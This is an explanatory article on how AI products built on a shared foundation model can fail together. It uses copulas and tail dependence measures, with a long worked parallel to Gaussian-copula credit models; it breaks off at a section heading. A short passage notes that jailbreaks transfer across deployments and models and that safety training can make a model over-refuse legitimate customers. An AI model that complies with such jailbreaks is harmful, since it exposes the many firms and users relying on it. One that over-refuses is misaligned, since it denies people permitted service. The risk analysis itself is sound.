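# Tail dependence among failures of systems built on a shared foundation model

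## What it means for deployments of one model to fail together

A foundation model, or base model, is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many products then use, with or without adaptation. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and pointed out that every product adapted from such a model inherits its flaws. A flaw in one model can therefore show up in many products, sometimes at the same time. In statistics, tail dependence is the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together. For AI products, it concerns how often a very large share of the products built on one model fail in the same period, not how often any one of them fails.

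More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). A limited number of models serve many sectors, so a fault in one can reach every application that depends on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this situation with the engineering term "single points of failure". Researchers call it a monoculture when most systems doing a kind of task rely on the same model or on closely similar ones.

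### A thousand assistants

Suppose that 1,000 firms each run an assistant on the same base model, and that each assistant has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given month. A thousand firms is a modest number by current standards. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the stock-market filing that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has 11,900 customers above the $100,000 mark.

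A deployment is one system in use, with its own prompts, data, tools and users. A retailer's customer service bot and an advertising agency's reporting tool are two deployments even if both send their questions to the same model. A failure is a yes-or-no event, and someone has to define what counts as one. For an assistant, it might mean leaking a customer's records, paying a claim it should have refused, or going offline for a day. An assistant that runs smoothly but makes bad decisions has also failed.

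The 1% is the marginal failure probability, written p, which is the chance that a given deployment fails in the period, whatever happens to the others. A firm can estimate p from its own records, but it cannot learn from them whether its failures tend to happen in the same months as other firms' failures.

Deployments fail independently if knowing which others failed doesn't change the chance that any remaining one fails. The number of failures among n independent deployments follows the binomial distribution, with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). For the thousand assistants, the mean is 10 failures a month and the standard deviation is √9.9, or about 3.1. Most months have between 4 and 16 failures. At least 15 failures occur in about one month in twelve, and at least 20 in about one month in 300, or once in 25 years. The chance of 30 or more in a month is about 2 in 10 million,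 or about one such month in 400,000 years.

Pooling more deployments makes the total even steadier relative to its mean. With 10,000 deployments, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the typical fluctuation falls from 31% of the mean to 10%. Insurers rely on this effect when they spread risk over many customers, and it depends on the individual risks being independent.

The usual measure of departure from independence is the event correlation, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no failure indicators. If p₁₂ is the chance that two given deployments both fail in the same month, and each has marginal probability p, then

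ρ = (p₁₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The event correlation ρ is 0 if two assistants fail independently and 1 if they always fail in the same months. Two independent assistants both fail in one month in 10,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises p₁₂ from 0.0001 to 0.00109, so the pair fails together about eleven times as often as if they were independent. An average of 10 of the thousand assistants fail each month whatever the correlation, so a long-run average of incidents cannot reveal dependence. The correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often hundreds fail together. That requires measures of dependence in the extremes.

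Any claim that systems fail together "too often" needs a baseline like the one above, and the choice of baseline is open to argument. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that a measurement of monoculture depends on what one takes independence to look like, and on which models and test questions one includes. Some questions are hard for every model, so even models with nothing in common will miss them together. The counterpart for the assistants is a hard month, say one in which a new tax rule trips up any system on any model. An analyst who compares that month with a flat 1% will blame the base model for it. Adjusting for difficulty carries the opposite risk. With only a few models in the sample, their shared blind spots look like hard questions, and the adjustment hides the dependence the analyst was trying to find. Whether the failures came from difficulty or from the base model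 may not matter to an insurer who has to pay for all of them, but it matters to someone deciding whether to buy a second model.

### What the deployments share

Deployments of one model most obviously share its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's output. If the weights encode a mistake, the same input tends to bring out that mistake in every deployment, though prompts and further training may lessen it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes how common this sharing is to the expense of large-scale training. Flaws can also spread to other models. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable defects may pass unnoticed to every model trained this way. Two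 products may therefore have the same weakness even if their models have different names.

Similar training data links failures less strongly than a shared model does, but it can affect models from different companies. Developers who train on similar text or images can end up with models that have the same gaps. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) gives the example of a model that turns geographic data into inputs for insurers' loss calculations. If it misrepresents one type of building construction, every insurer using it may misjudge those buildings. A competing model with the same gap in its training data could repeat the error.

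In safety training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The characteristic failure of this training is the jailbreak, text that gets the model to comply anyway. A jailbreak that works on one assistant has a good chance of working on the other 999, and several studies cited in *Foundational Challenges* found that jailbreaks also transfer between different language models. Safety training can also make a model refuse too much, in which case the model will turn away legitimate customers at all the firms.

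Model updates can cause failures that begin on a specific date. Blier-Wong notes that when an insurer adopts a new version, its pricing and reserves can shift on the same day. The provider can also change settings, such as how much computation the model uses for reasoning, without changing the version name, so that a firm's earlier tests no longer apply to the service it is buying. Failures can also begin when a provider retires a model that customers have built workflows on, a risk Rijo found in Anthropic's filing.

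Serving infrastructure means the data centres, cloud services and software that run the model and deliver its answers. When it fails, answers are late or missing rather than wrong. An insurer that uses a model to read claim documents may have to stop paying claims until the service returns. The standard example of this pattern, from outside AI, is a faulty update to cybersecurity software that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024.

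The last layer is outside the model. Assistants that read the same news feed, web page or market price at the same moment can all receive the same false information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which trading agents made synchronized errors after reading misleading information, and it concludes that using more models from more providers would not address the main cause. This evidence comes from simulation, and real markets have features that could dampen or amplify the effect.

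Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen sort these ties into two groups, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). "Concentration" covers shared providers, models and infrastructure. "Correlation" covers separate systems that fail alike because their data, design or decision logic are similar, with no common supplier and no outage. This use of "correlation" is looser than the event correlation defined above. The distinction is useful, but the study rests on 50 interviews, 36 with Zurich's own executives, and *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (Business Quarter, 2026) points out that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

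The number of suppliers a firm has is a poor guide to how exposed it is, because a backup from a different vendor may run on the same base model or in the same cloud. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about counting model families. It recommends checking how similarly the models behave, then testing that similarity against real failures.

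### Common shock, contagion and coincidence

A bad month among the thousand assistants can happen in three ways. One is a common shock, in which a single cause, such as a defective update or a cloud outage, makes many deployments fail together. Let π be the probability of such a shock in a given period.

Contagion is the spread of failure from one system to another. For example, one firm's assistant might invent a product recall and email it to the firm's suppliers. The suppliers' assistants might then accept the message, cancel orders and notify their own customers, whose assistants do the same. The damage spreads through the connections between the firms, without any outside event striking them all, and it would stop at the first firm if the suppliers checked the message.

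Sharing a model also matters for contagion, because an assistant on the same base model as the one that invented the recall may rate it just as plausible, and is therefore a weak check on it. This makes contagion hard to distinguish from a common shock in the record, but the two need different remedies. Cutting the links between firms stops contagion but doesn't fix a defective update. The order of events is often the best clue, because contagion needs a path and time to spread, while a shock can hit firms that have never exchanged a message.

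Failures are coincidental when they have neither a common cause nor a link between them. If p is 1%, a thousand independent assistants will average 10 failures a month and have 15 or more about once a year, so 15 failures in a month are weak evidence of a pattern. Thirty would be very unlikely by chance. But if p has gradually risen to 2%, independent assistants will have 30 or more failures in about one month in fifty, without any single event causing them. So before concluding that the thousand assistants are failing together, an investigator should check whether they have all become less reliable.

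### From a shared flaw to a simultaneous failure

A flaw present in every copy of a model does not necessarily make the copies fail together. Suppose the flaw surfaces only when a customer words a refund request in one unusual way, and such requests reach the firms at unrelated times. If each firm has a 1% chance of failure each month, the thousand firms will have about 120 failures over the year, or one every three days. The monthly counts will have exactly the same distribution as the independent baseline, even though every failure has the same origin.

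Scattered triggers also leave time for repair. If the provider recognises the flaw after the first failure and fixes it everywhere within two days, the expected number of further failures is about 0.7. But the same flaw in the weights could be triggered by a calendar date, a news story that all the assistants read, or a message that an attacker sends to them all. A thousand deployments can then fail within the hour, too soon for a two-day repair to prevent any of the failures.

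How much time there is depends on the layer. The entries below are rough expectations from how each layer works, not measurements.

| Shared layer | What sets off the failure | Time to reach most deployments | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An input that exposes the flaw | Months if users stumble on it, hours if the input spreads | The model's developer |
| Training data | The same, in rival models as well | The same | Each developer separately |
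| Safety training | An attack that someone publishes | Hours or days | The developer, sometimes the firm with a filter |
| Updates | The release of a new version | Minutes where firms take it automatically, longer elsewhere | The developer, by restoring the old version |
| Serving infrastructure | An outage or overload | Seconds or minutes | The model or cloud provider |
| Outside information | A false or malicious item | As fast as the systems read it | The publisher, or each firm |

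Quick repair also requires someone to notice that the incidents share a cause. With the refund flaw, each firm sees one odd mistake and perhaps settles with one customer. Cueto reports Zurich's view that such a pattern may emerge only through claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits at otherwise unrelated organisations. By then the flaw may have been causing errors for a year. Whether those errors count as one event depends partly on who is counting. A firm that needs a working backup cares whether the systems fail at the same time. But for an insurer with annual policies, a flaw that affects 500 customers one by one over the year can cost as much as one that affects them all on the same morning.

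A common model has an advantage at this stage because one correction can reach every firm that adopts it, as Blier-Wong observes. But those firms may also respond to the correction together. If it raises the estimated flood risk for a region, several insurers may increase their reserves or withdraw cover there at the same time, even though the new estimate is correct.

The harms from several failures can add up or compound. They add up when each failure does the same damage regardless of the others. If each one costs a firm $10,000, a thousand failures cost $10 million, whether they happen in an hour or over a decade. Harms compound when one failure removes the protection against another. Suppose a person applies to three lenders, each of which wrongly rejects 1% of good applicants. If the lenders' errors are independent, all three reject a good applicant in one case in a million. If they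 all make the same errors, this happens in one case in a hundred, and applying to more than one lender doesn't help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies this kind of harm and examines whether one dataset can yield several accurate models that are much less likely to all fail on the same person than a single model is to fail on that person.

Compounding is not automatic either. Blier-Wong cautions that the same error can lead to quite different financial results when exposures, further training and calculations differ. A model that underestimates a river's flood risk may ruin an insurer with thousands of houses on the bank, but cost another almost nothing because its customers live on a hill.

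## How dependence between extreme events is measured

The event correlation considers only whether a failure happened and ignores the size of the loss. An insurer worries most about many large losses in the same month. The tools for measuring how strongly large losses tend to occur together come from statistics and finance.

X and Y are the dollar losses that errors by two of the thousand assistants, A and B, cause their respective firms in a given month. Larger values are worse, so the relevant extremes are in the upper tail, the far right of each distribution. Writers on finance often study returns instead, where disasters are in the lower tail, so their formulas must be converted for the upper tail.

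### Why correlation is a poor guide

The ordinary correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If the quantities are jointly normal (the two-variable version of the bell curve), this one number fully describes their dependence. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2002), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, warned risk managers against relying on correlation alone for other distributions. In those distributions, zero correlation does not imply independence, and two pairs of risks with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often both risks cause severe losses together.

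Correlation also changes with the sizes of the losses, even if the bad months coincide exactly as before. Suppose that the logarithms of the two losses are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of σ each. From a formula that Schmidt (2006) gives in *Coping with Copulas*, the correlation between the dollar losses themselves is

(e^(0.5σ²) − 1) / (e^(σ²) − 1).

The correlation between the losses of A and B is 0.38 when σ is 1, 0.12 when σ is 2 and 0.01 when σ is 3. Raising σ makes the large losses larger relative to the rest but leaves the months in the same rank order, so A and B have their worst months together equally often in all three cases. If a few months account for most of the cost of AI incidents, a correlation near zero will be weak evidence that systems rarely have their worst months together.

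A single unusual year can also distort the coefficient. Staudt (2010), in *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas*, examined yearly loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) for several lines of insurance in Texas from 1986 to 2008. General liability and commercial property had a correlation of −0.10, as if losses in one tended to offset losses in the other. One outlier produced the negative sign, and a rank-based measure implied a correlation of +0.25.

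Kendall's tau measures the dependence between the monthly losses of the two assistants, A and B. For two months picked at random, it is the probability that the month that was worse for A was also worse for B, minus the probability that it wasn't. Dollar amounts don't affect tau, and neither do a few outliers. But tau gives ordinary months the same weight as terrible ones, and nearly all months are ordinary, so it provides little information about the extremes.

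### Separating dependence from the individual distributions

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one and describes all the dependence between the variables. Let X and Y be the dollars that A and B lose in a month, let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x, and let G(y) be the probability that Y is at most y. Then U = F(X) and V = G(Y) rank each loss on a scale from 0 to 1. A month with U = 0.99 is worse for A than 99% of its months. If the losses vary continuously, U and V are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever F and G are, so any pattern in the pairs (U, V) is dependence. The copula C(u, v) is the probability that U is at most u and V is at most v.

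Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that this separation always works. If H(x, y) is the chance that A loses at most x and B at most y in the same month, there is a copula C such that

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

Conversely, by the same theorem, any copula combined with any two individual distributions gives a valid joint distribution (Hakwa, Jäger-Ambrożewicz and Rüdiger, *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR*, 2012). When F and G are continuous, only one copula fits the joint distribution H, and it is C(u, v) = H(F⁻¹(u), G⁻¹(v)).

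Suppose that A loses more than $20,000 in its worst 1% of months and B loses more than $300,000 in its worst 1%. The chance that both happen in the same month is

1 − 0.99 − 0.99 + C(0.99, 0.99).

If A and B are independent, C(u, v) = uv, so C(0.99, 0.99) is 0.9801 and the two bad months coincide once in 10,000 months. If A and B always have the same rank, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, and the bad months coincide once in 100 months. Under the Gumbel copula with parameter 1.5, one of the copulas below, they coincide about once in 240 months.

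The dollar amounts don't affect this calculation. If B's firm and all its losses doubled in size, the threshold would rise to $600,000 and the three answers would stay the same. Schmidt gives the example of dice, where numbering the faces 11 to 16 instead of 1 to 6 changes the joint distribution of two throws but not the dependence between them.

### The tail dependence coefficient

The tail dependence coefficient λ is the limiting chance that one variable is extreme given that the other is, as the threshold for "extreme" moves outwards. Write x_q for the loss that A stays below in a share q of months, and y_q for B's equivalent. Then

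λ = lim P(Y > y_q | X > x_q) as q → 1,

and in terms of the copula

λ = lim (1 − 2q + C(q, q)) / (1 − q) as q → 1.

Each assistant has its own threshold, so a month counts as extreme relative to that assistant's other months. A λ of 0.25 means that B also has an extreme month in about a quarter of A's extreme months, however extreme the thresholds. If λ is 0, that share shrinks towards zero as the thresholds become more extreme, and statisticians call the pair asymptotically independent. The pair may still be strongly dependent in ordinary months.

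The value of λ depends on the family of copulas:

- The Gaussian copula is the dependence pattern of two jointly normal variables. Its one parameter is their correlation, written r here because ρ stands for the event correlation. λ is 0 for every r below 1. The one-factor Gaussian model that banks applied to mortgage securities extends this copula to many borrowers.
- The Student t copula has a correlation r and a second parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, with smaller values of ν giving more joint extremes. λ = 2t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r))), where t_{ν+1} is the cumulative distribution function of a t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom.
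- The Gumbel copula has a parameter θ of at least 1, and λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ).
- The Clayton copula has its joint extremes in the lower tail, where the coefficient is 2^(−1/θ) for θ above 0. Its upper-tail value is 0. For losses, one uses the flipped version, the copula of 1 − U and 1 − V, which moves the same coefficient to the upper tail.

For a t copula with ν = 4 and r = 0.5, the fraction under the root is 5 × 0.5/1.5 = 1.667, and its square root is 1.291. A t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below −1.291 with probability 0.127, so λ is about 0.25. Raising ν to 10 with the same r lowers λ to 0.08. With ν = 4 and r = 0, λ is also 0.08, even though the two variables are uncorrelated.

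### Why the Gaussian value is zero

Suppose that the monthly failure levels of systems A and B are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is r. If A's level in one month is some high value z, B's expected level that month is rz, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). To reach z as well, B must exceed its expected level by (1 − r)z, which is z√((1 − r)/(1 + r)) standard deviations. That number grows in proportion to z, so the probability that B also reaches z falls towards zero as z increases, even if r is close to 1.

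With r = 0.5, the gap is 0.58z. At the edge of A's worst 5% of months, z is 1.64 and B must exceed its expectation by 0.95 standard deviations, which it does 17% of the time. At the edge of the worst 0.1%, z is 3.09, the gap is 1.78 standard deviations and the chance is below 4%. Including months beyond the edge raises these probabilities only somewhat, because a normal variable that passes a high level rarely passes it by much. The chance falls at more extreme levels because A needs bad luck of its own to reach them, and B does not share that luck.

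The t copula behaves differently because its two variables are correlated normal variables divided by the same random number. When that number is close to zero, both results become huge. The more extreme A's loss is, the more likely it is that a small divisor caused it, and B has the same divisor.

Schmidt points out, however, that a shared multiplier makes λ positive only if it has a heavy tail of its own, and that most mixtures of this kind have a λ of zero. If a bad model release could at most triple the losses of two assistants with normally distributed losses, λ would remain 0. It would be positive only if the release could multiply the losses by arbitrarily large factors, and the probability of larger factors fell slowly enough.

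### What happens before the limit

The table gives the chance that B is in its worst 5%, 1% or 0.1% of months when A is in the same part of its own distribution. It uses these fixed thresholds because no firm experiences the limiting case that defines the tail dependence coefficient. All the copulas except independence have a Kendall's tau of one third, so this rank correlation can't distinguish them.

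| Copula | Worst 5% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% | Limit (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Gaussian, r = 0.5 | 24.4% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Student t, r = 0.5, ν = 4 | 33.9% | 28.8% | 26.3% | 25.3% |
| Gumbel, θ = 1.5 | 43.6% | 41.7% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Flipped Clayton, θ = 1 | 51.3% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The Gaussian and t copulas look fairly similar at the 5% threshold, but at the 0.1% threshold a joint disaster is almost five times as likely under the t copula as under the Gaussian. Someone who chose between them based on moderately bad months could easily pick the wrong copula and badly misjudge the risk in rare, extreme months.

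The Gaussian figures also fall slowly. At the worst 0.1%, they are still 54 times the independent value, and at the worst 0.01%, B still joins A in 2.3% of cases. With r = 0.9, the Gaussian figure at the worst 0.1% is 44%, compared with 26% for the t copula in the table, although λ is 0 for the Gaussian and 0.25 for the t copula. So a λ of zero doesn't mean two systems can safely be treated as independent, and ranking pairs by λ can put them in the wrong order at every threshold a firm will meet in practice.

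The coefficient χ̄ helps to distinguish between cases where λ is zero by measuring how quickly joint extremes become rare. OpenTURNS's *Tail dependence coefficients*, a page in the manual of a statistics library, lists both coefficients and notes that specialists in extreme values write λ as χ. The coefficient χ̄ is the limit of 2 log(1 − q)/log P(X > x_q, Y > y_q), minus 1. It equals 0 for independent variables, r for the Gaussian copula, and 1 whenever λ is positive. An analyst who reports both λ and χ̄ can distinguish a Gaussian pair with r = 0.9 from one with r = 0.1.

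Copula families with a positive λ also differ in the shape of the dependence. The t copula is symmetric, so unusually quiet months coincide as often as unusually bad ones. Its shared divisor also produces some months in which one variable is extremely high and the other extremely low, which would be strange for two assistants with the same fault. The Gumbel and flipped Clayton copulas avoid this because their λ is positive only at the bad end. Far enough into the tail, these differences narrow, and the size of λ matters more than the choice among these families. Demarta and McNeil, in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, found that simpler copulas can stand in for the t in extreme conditions, the Gumbel for the largest values over many periods and the Clayton for observations beyond a joint threshold.

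### Pairs, and failures without a size

λ describes two variables at a time. Add a third assistant, and suppose that λ is 0.25 for every pair. In one version of events, a quarter of each assistant's extreme months strike all three together, and the rest strike it alone. In another, a quarter of A's extreme months are shared with B only, a quarter with C only, and half strike A alone, with the same pattern for B and C. The three pairwise coefficients are identical. But all three assistants have an extreme month together fairly often in the first version, and never in the second. Pools of hundreds of deployments leave far more room for such differences, and models that specify the common shock itself deal with them more directly.

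The coefficient also requires a measure of severity that can keep rising. "The assistant leaked a customer's records" has only one threshold, which cannot be raised. Records of such failures give the marginal probability p for each assistant and the probability p₁₂ that both fail. These determine the copula's value only at the interior point (1 − p, 1 − p), and infinitely many copulas share that value. Sklar's theorem still holds, but as Schmidt notes, the copula is no longer unique when the variables are discrete.

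Staudt's example of two reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, shows that the probability of joint default depends on the choice of copula even when Kendall's tau is fixed. Each reinsurer has a 3% chance of default, and the assumed tau is 0.25. The probability that both default is 0.4% with a Gaussian copula and 1.0% with the Gumbel copula or either of two related copulas, all three of which have a tail dependence coefficient λ of about 0.3. The correlation between the two default events is about 0.11 with the Gaussian copula and 0.31 with the other three.

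Default records could show which of those two figures is closer to the truth, but not the value of λ. With r raised to about 0.69, the Gaussian copula also gives a joint default probability of 1.0%, so it fits the records as well as the Gumbel does. But for rarer events, which each reinsurer has a 0.1% chance of suffering, the chance that the second suffers one if the first does is about 15% under the Gaussian copula and 32% under the Gumbel.

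Many AI failures have a size that can be recorded, such as the loss per deployment in a month, the number of incidents, the hours of downtime or the number of customers affected. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends copulas for outcomes of this kind, such as completion time, cost and the number of defects. Counts work less well if most months have no incidents or only one, because many months are then tied and the copula is again not unique. A measure with a maximum value has the same problem among the worst events. If the measure is hours offline per day, every full-day outage scores 24, so the worst events are again recorded only as having happened or not.

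The result also depends on the length of the period. If a flaw causes a large loss for A in March and for B in April, monthly figures will show two separate extreme losses, while annual figures will show a joint one. λ compares ranks and doesn't measure the amount of money lost, so two tiny firms can have the same λ as two banks.

### The difficulty of estimating λ

An estimate of λ must come from extreme observations, which are scarce. In *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005) tested the main methods on simulated data with known values of λ. One of their test distributions had a correlation parameter of 0.5 and a λ of zero. On samples of 5,000 observations from it, three methods that assume no particular copula gave average estimates of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.36.

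On data with no tail dependence, the worst of the three methods gave an average estimate of 0.36 with both 250 and 5,000 observations. The standard deviation of its estimates fell from 0.044 to 0.010, so an analyst with the larger sample would have reported a narrow margin of error around a wrong value. All three methods did well on t-distributed data with a true λ of 0.44, where their average estimates at 5,000 observations were between 0.42 and 0.45. The methods can therefore measure tail dependence that exists but are bad at recognising its absence.

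Slow convergence explains part of this. The method that averaged 0.24 divides the number of times both variables exceed a chosen high threshold by the number of times that one does. Its result can describe moderately bad months fairly well and still estimate the limit poorly. A firm planning for a one-in-a-hundred month may find the result at that threshold more useful than the limit, provided nobody extrapolates it to rarer events.

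Plotting the data doesn't reliably show whether tail dependence is present either. Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, for which λ is 0, and 2,000 from a Gumbel copula with a λ of about 0.64. The two scatter plots looked much the same, and one standard estimator gave nearly the same values for both at every threshold. They advise using several estimators and testing for tail dependence before measuring it.

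Collecting five thousand monthly observations would take 417 years. A firm with five years of records has 60 months, of which three are in its worst 5%. If it compares those three with another firm's records, the Gaussian copula in the table predicts 0.7 shared bad months and the t copula predicts 1.0, a difference too small to detect. Daily figures would give more observations, but they would not be independent, since a week-long incident would supply seven of them. The provider may also replace the model before the record is long enough to use. A thousand assistants form 499,500 pairs, but all of these pairs are observed over the same 60 months.

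Because data on AI failures is scarce, Perrier proposes starting with a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process, such as older warehouse machinery. The analyst adds a small probability of an extreme failure, then revises the result as real incidents accumulate. This can give a first version of F and G, but the copula must be chosen separately. Perrier lists the Gaussian, t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas as candidates.

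With little data, the choice of copula largely determines the answer. Staudt fitted three copulas to several thousand days of share returns for two large reinsurers, from 1996 to 2008. All three had a Kendall's tau of 0.25, but for joint crashes the Gaussian fit gave a tail coefficient λ of 0, the t fit gave 0.17 and the Clayton fit gave 0.35. Knowledge of how the systems work can narrow the range. Suppose A and B take the same model updates on the same day, and a bad update can cause losses as large as any that either has from other causes. An analyst then has a better reason to reject a λ of zero than a scatter plot could provide.

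## The Gaussian copula and the collapse of structured credit

Between about 2000 and 2007, banks and rating agencies used the Gaussian copula to estimate the probability that many loans would default together. They built a very large market on those estimates, and the losses in 2007 and 2008 helped bring down several of the firms involved.

### How a pool of loans becomes a safe bond

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a security backed by a pool of loans or bonds. A bank sets up a separate legal vehicle, which buys the pool with investors' money and pays the investors out of the borrowers' repayments. The investors hold ranked layers called tranches, and each loss falls on the lowest tranche that still has money left.

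*The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes a typical structure in which the equity tranche covers the first 5% of the pool's value, the mezzanine tranche the next 15% and the senior tranche the remaining 80%. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 loans of equal size, and lenders recover nothing from a loan that defaults. The first 50 defaults wipe out the equity tranche, the next 150 wipe out the mezzanine tranche, and the senior tranche starts to lose money at the 201st.

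If each of 1,000 loans has a 5% chance of default, the expected number of defaults is 50. If the loans are independent, the standard deviation is 6.9, so 200 defaults would be 22 standard deviations above the mean, which for practical purposes never happens. This is how a pool with an average rating of BBB could produce a senior tranche rated AAA. The reliability of that AAA rating depends on how accurately the loans' departure from independence is estimated.

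Dependence between defaults moves losses between tranches without changing the expected total. Donnelly and Embrechts show this with a pool of 125 bonds whose equity, mezzanine and senior tranches cover defaults 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. As correlation rises, years with almost no defaults and years with very many both become more common, so the equity tranche's expected loss falls and the senior tranche's rises. The mezzanine tranche's expected loss rises with correlation if each bond has a 1% chance of default, and falls if each has a 4% chance.

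### Li's proposal

Between 1987 and 1991, the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek derived a formula for the losses on a large pool of loans. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) trace the later models back to it in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*. Vasicek's formula covered only whether a borrower defaulted within one fixed period, and so did CreditMetrics, the risk software that J.P. Morgan released in 1997.

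Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, removed this limit by modelling the time until each borrower defaults. David Li had trained in actuarial science, where researchers were using copulas to price pensions for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. Li treated a default as the death of a company. The method has four steps:

1. For each borrower, work out the probability of default by every future date. Li took these probabilities from the market prices of the borrower's debt, arguing that rating agencies react more slowly than markets.
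2. Choose a copula to join the borrowers' separate distributions.
3. Draw a set of dependent ranks between 0 and 1 from the copula, and convert each borrower's rank into a default date.
4. Calculate what the security would pay given those dates, then repeat many times and average.

Li's examples used the Gaussian copula, which the paper shows was already implicit in CreditMetrics. But the theory allowed any copula, and Li listed others. One gives two borrowers the same rank with probability w and unrelated ranks otherwise. Its tail dependence coefficient λ is w, so the paper contained an alternative in which extreme events occur together.

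### The one-factor model

Banks usually simplified the Gaussian copula by assuming that all the dependence comes from one shared factor. Each borrower i has a hidden number W_i, which one can think of as the value of the borrower's assets:

W_i = √r · Z + √(1 − r) · ε_i.

Z is the shared factor, often interpreted as the state of the economy, and ε_i is borrower i's own luck. Z and the ε_i are independent standard normal variables, and W_i is then standard normal too. The latent correlation, r, is the correlation between the hidden numbers W_i and W_j of any two borrowers.

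Borrower i defaults if W_i falls below a threshold. To give each borrower a default probability of p, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For p = 5%, the threshold is −1.645.

Once Z has a known value z, only the borrowers' own luck remains, so their defaults are independent. Each borrower then defaults with the conditional probability

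p(z) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √r · z) / √(1 − r) ).

With p = 5% and r = 0.3, this is 2.5% in an average economy (z = 0) and 25.6% in a severe slump (z = −2).

In a large pool, the borrowers' own luck averages out, and the share of loans that default is almost exactly p(z). The share L exceeds a level x whenever Z is low enough, which happens with probability

P(L > x) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − r) · Φ⁻¹(x)) / √r ).

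This is Vasicek's result. For the senior tranche in the example, x is 20%, and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842. At a latent correlation of 0.1, the fraction is (−1.645 + 0.798)/0.316 = −2.68, so the tranche loses money with probability 0.37%. At 0.3, the fraction is (−1.645 + 0.704)/0.548 = −1.72, and the probability is 4.3%. The average number of defaults is 50 in both cases, but the senior tranche is more than eleven times as likely to lose money at the higher correlation.

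The latent correlation r is much larger than the event correlation ρ, the correlation between the defaults themselves. In this example, r = 0.1 corresponds to ρ = 0.026 and r = 0.3 to ρ = 0.098. An analyst who measured an event correlation of 0.098 and entered it in the formula as r would get a probability of 0.35% instead of 4.3%. The event correlation also depends on the length of the period. In one of Li's examples, where r = 0.1, ρ rises from 0.021 over six months to 0.038 over twelve.

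### One pool, several correlations

In 2003 and 2004, J.P. Morgan and other banks created standard tranches on fixed lists of companies, such as 125 investment-grade companies in North America. These tranches traded often enough to have credible prices. Traders could therefore work backwards from a tranche's price to its implied correlation, the value of r at which the Gaussian model reproduced that price.

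Since r describes the whole pool, all of the pool's tranches should have had the same implied correlation. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that in practice the highest tranche always had a higher implied correlation than the mezzanine tranches. When plotted across the tranches, the values dipped in the middle, a pattern traders called a correlation smile or skew. This companion article draws on the same 114 interviews with people in the market.

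Mezzanine tranches caused a further problem. Their expected loss can both rise and fall as r increases, so some prices matched two values of r and others matched none. A team at J.P. Morgan proposed a workaround called base correlation. One European index had tranches covering losses of 0–3%, 3–6%, 6–9%, 9–12% and 12–22%. From the traded prices, the team inferred prices for tranches of 0–6%, 0–9% and so on, and calculated a separate r for each. The expected loss of a tranche that starts at zero only falls as r rises, so no price can match two values. The 3–6% tranche is then valued as the 0–6% tranche minus the 0–3% tranche, each with its own r.

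Base correlation could fit market prices exactly because it had one adjustable number for each tranche. The numbers still differed between tranches, although they described the same companies. A modeller whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed before the crisis called the result "not a model but an elaborate interpolation".

A pool with non-Gaussian dependence would produce the same symptoms. Suppose the loans in the example, each with a 5% chance of default, follow a Student t copula with r = 0.1 and four degrees of freedom. The probability that more than 20% of them default is then 5.4%, and the probability that more than 30% default is 1.8%. A Gaussian model matches the first figure at r = 0.37 but the second at r = 0.33. The probability that more than 10% default is 16.2%, which a Gaussian model cannot match at any r because its maximum is 15.1%. Researchers have since found a similar misfit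 in data on the errors of language models.

The smile was evidence of a fault in the model, but it did not show what the fault was. Tranche prices also include any extra return investors demand for bearing the risk of a disaster, so a high implied correlation for the safest tranche may partly reflect fear of a crash.

### From 2005 to 2008

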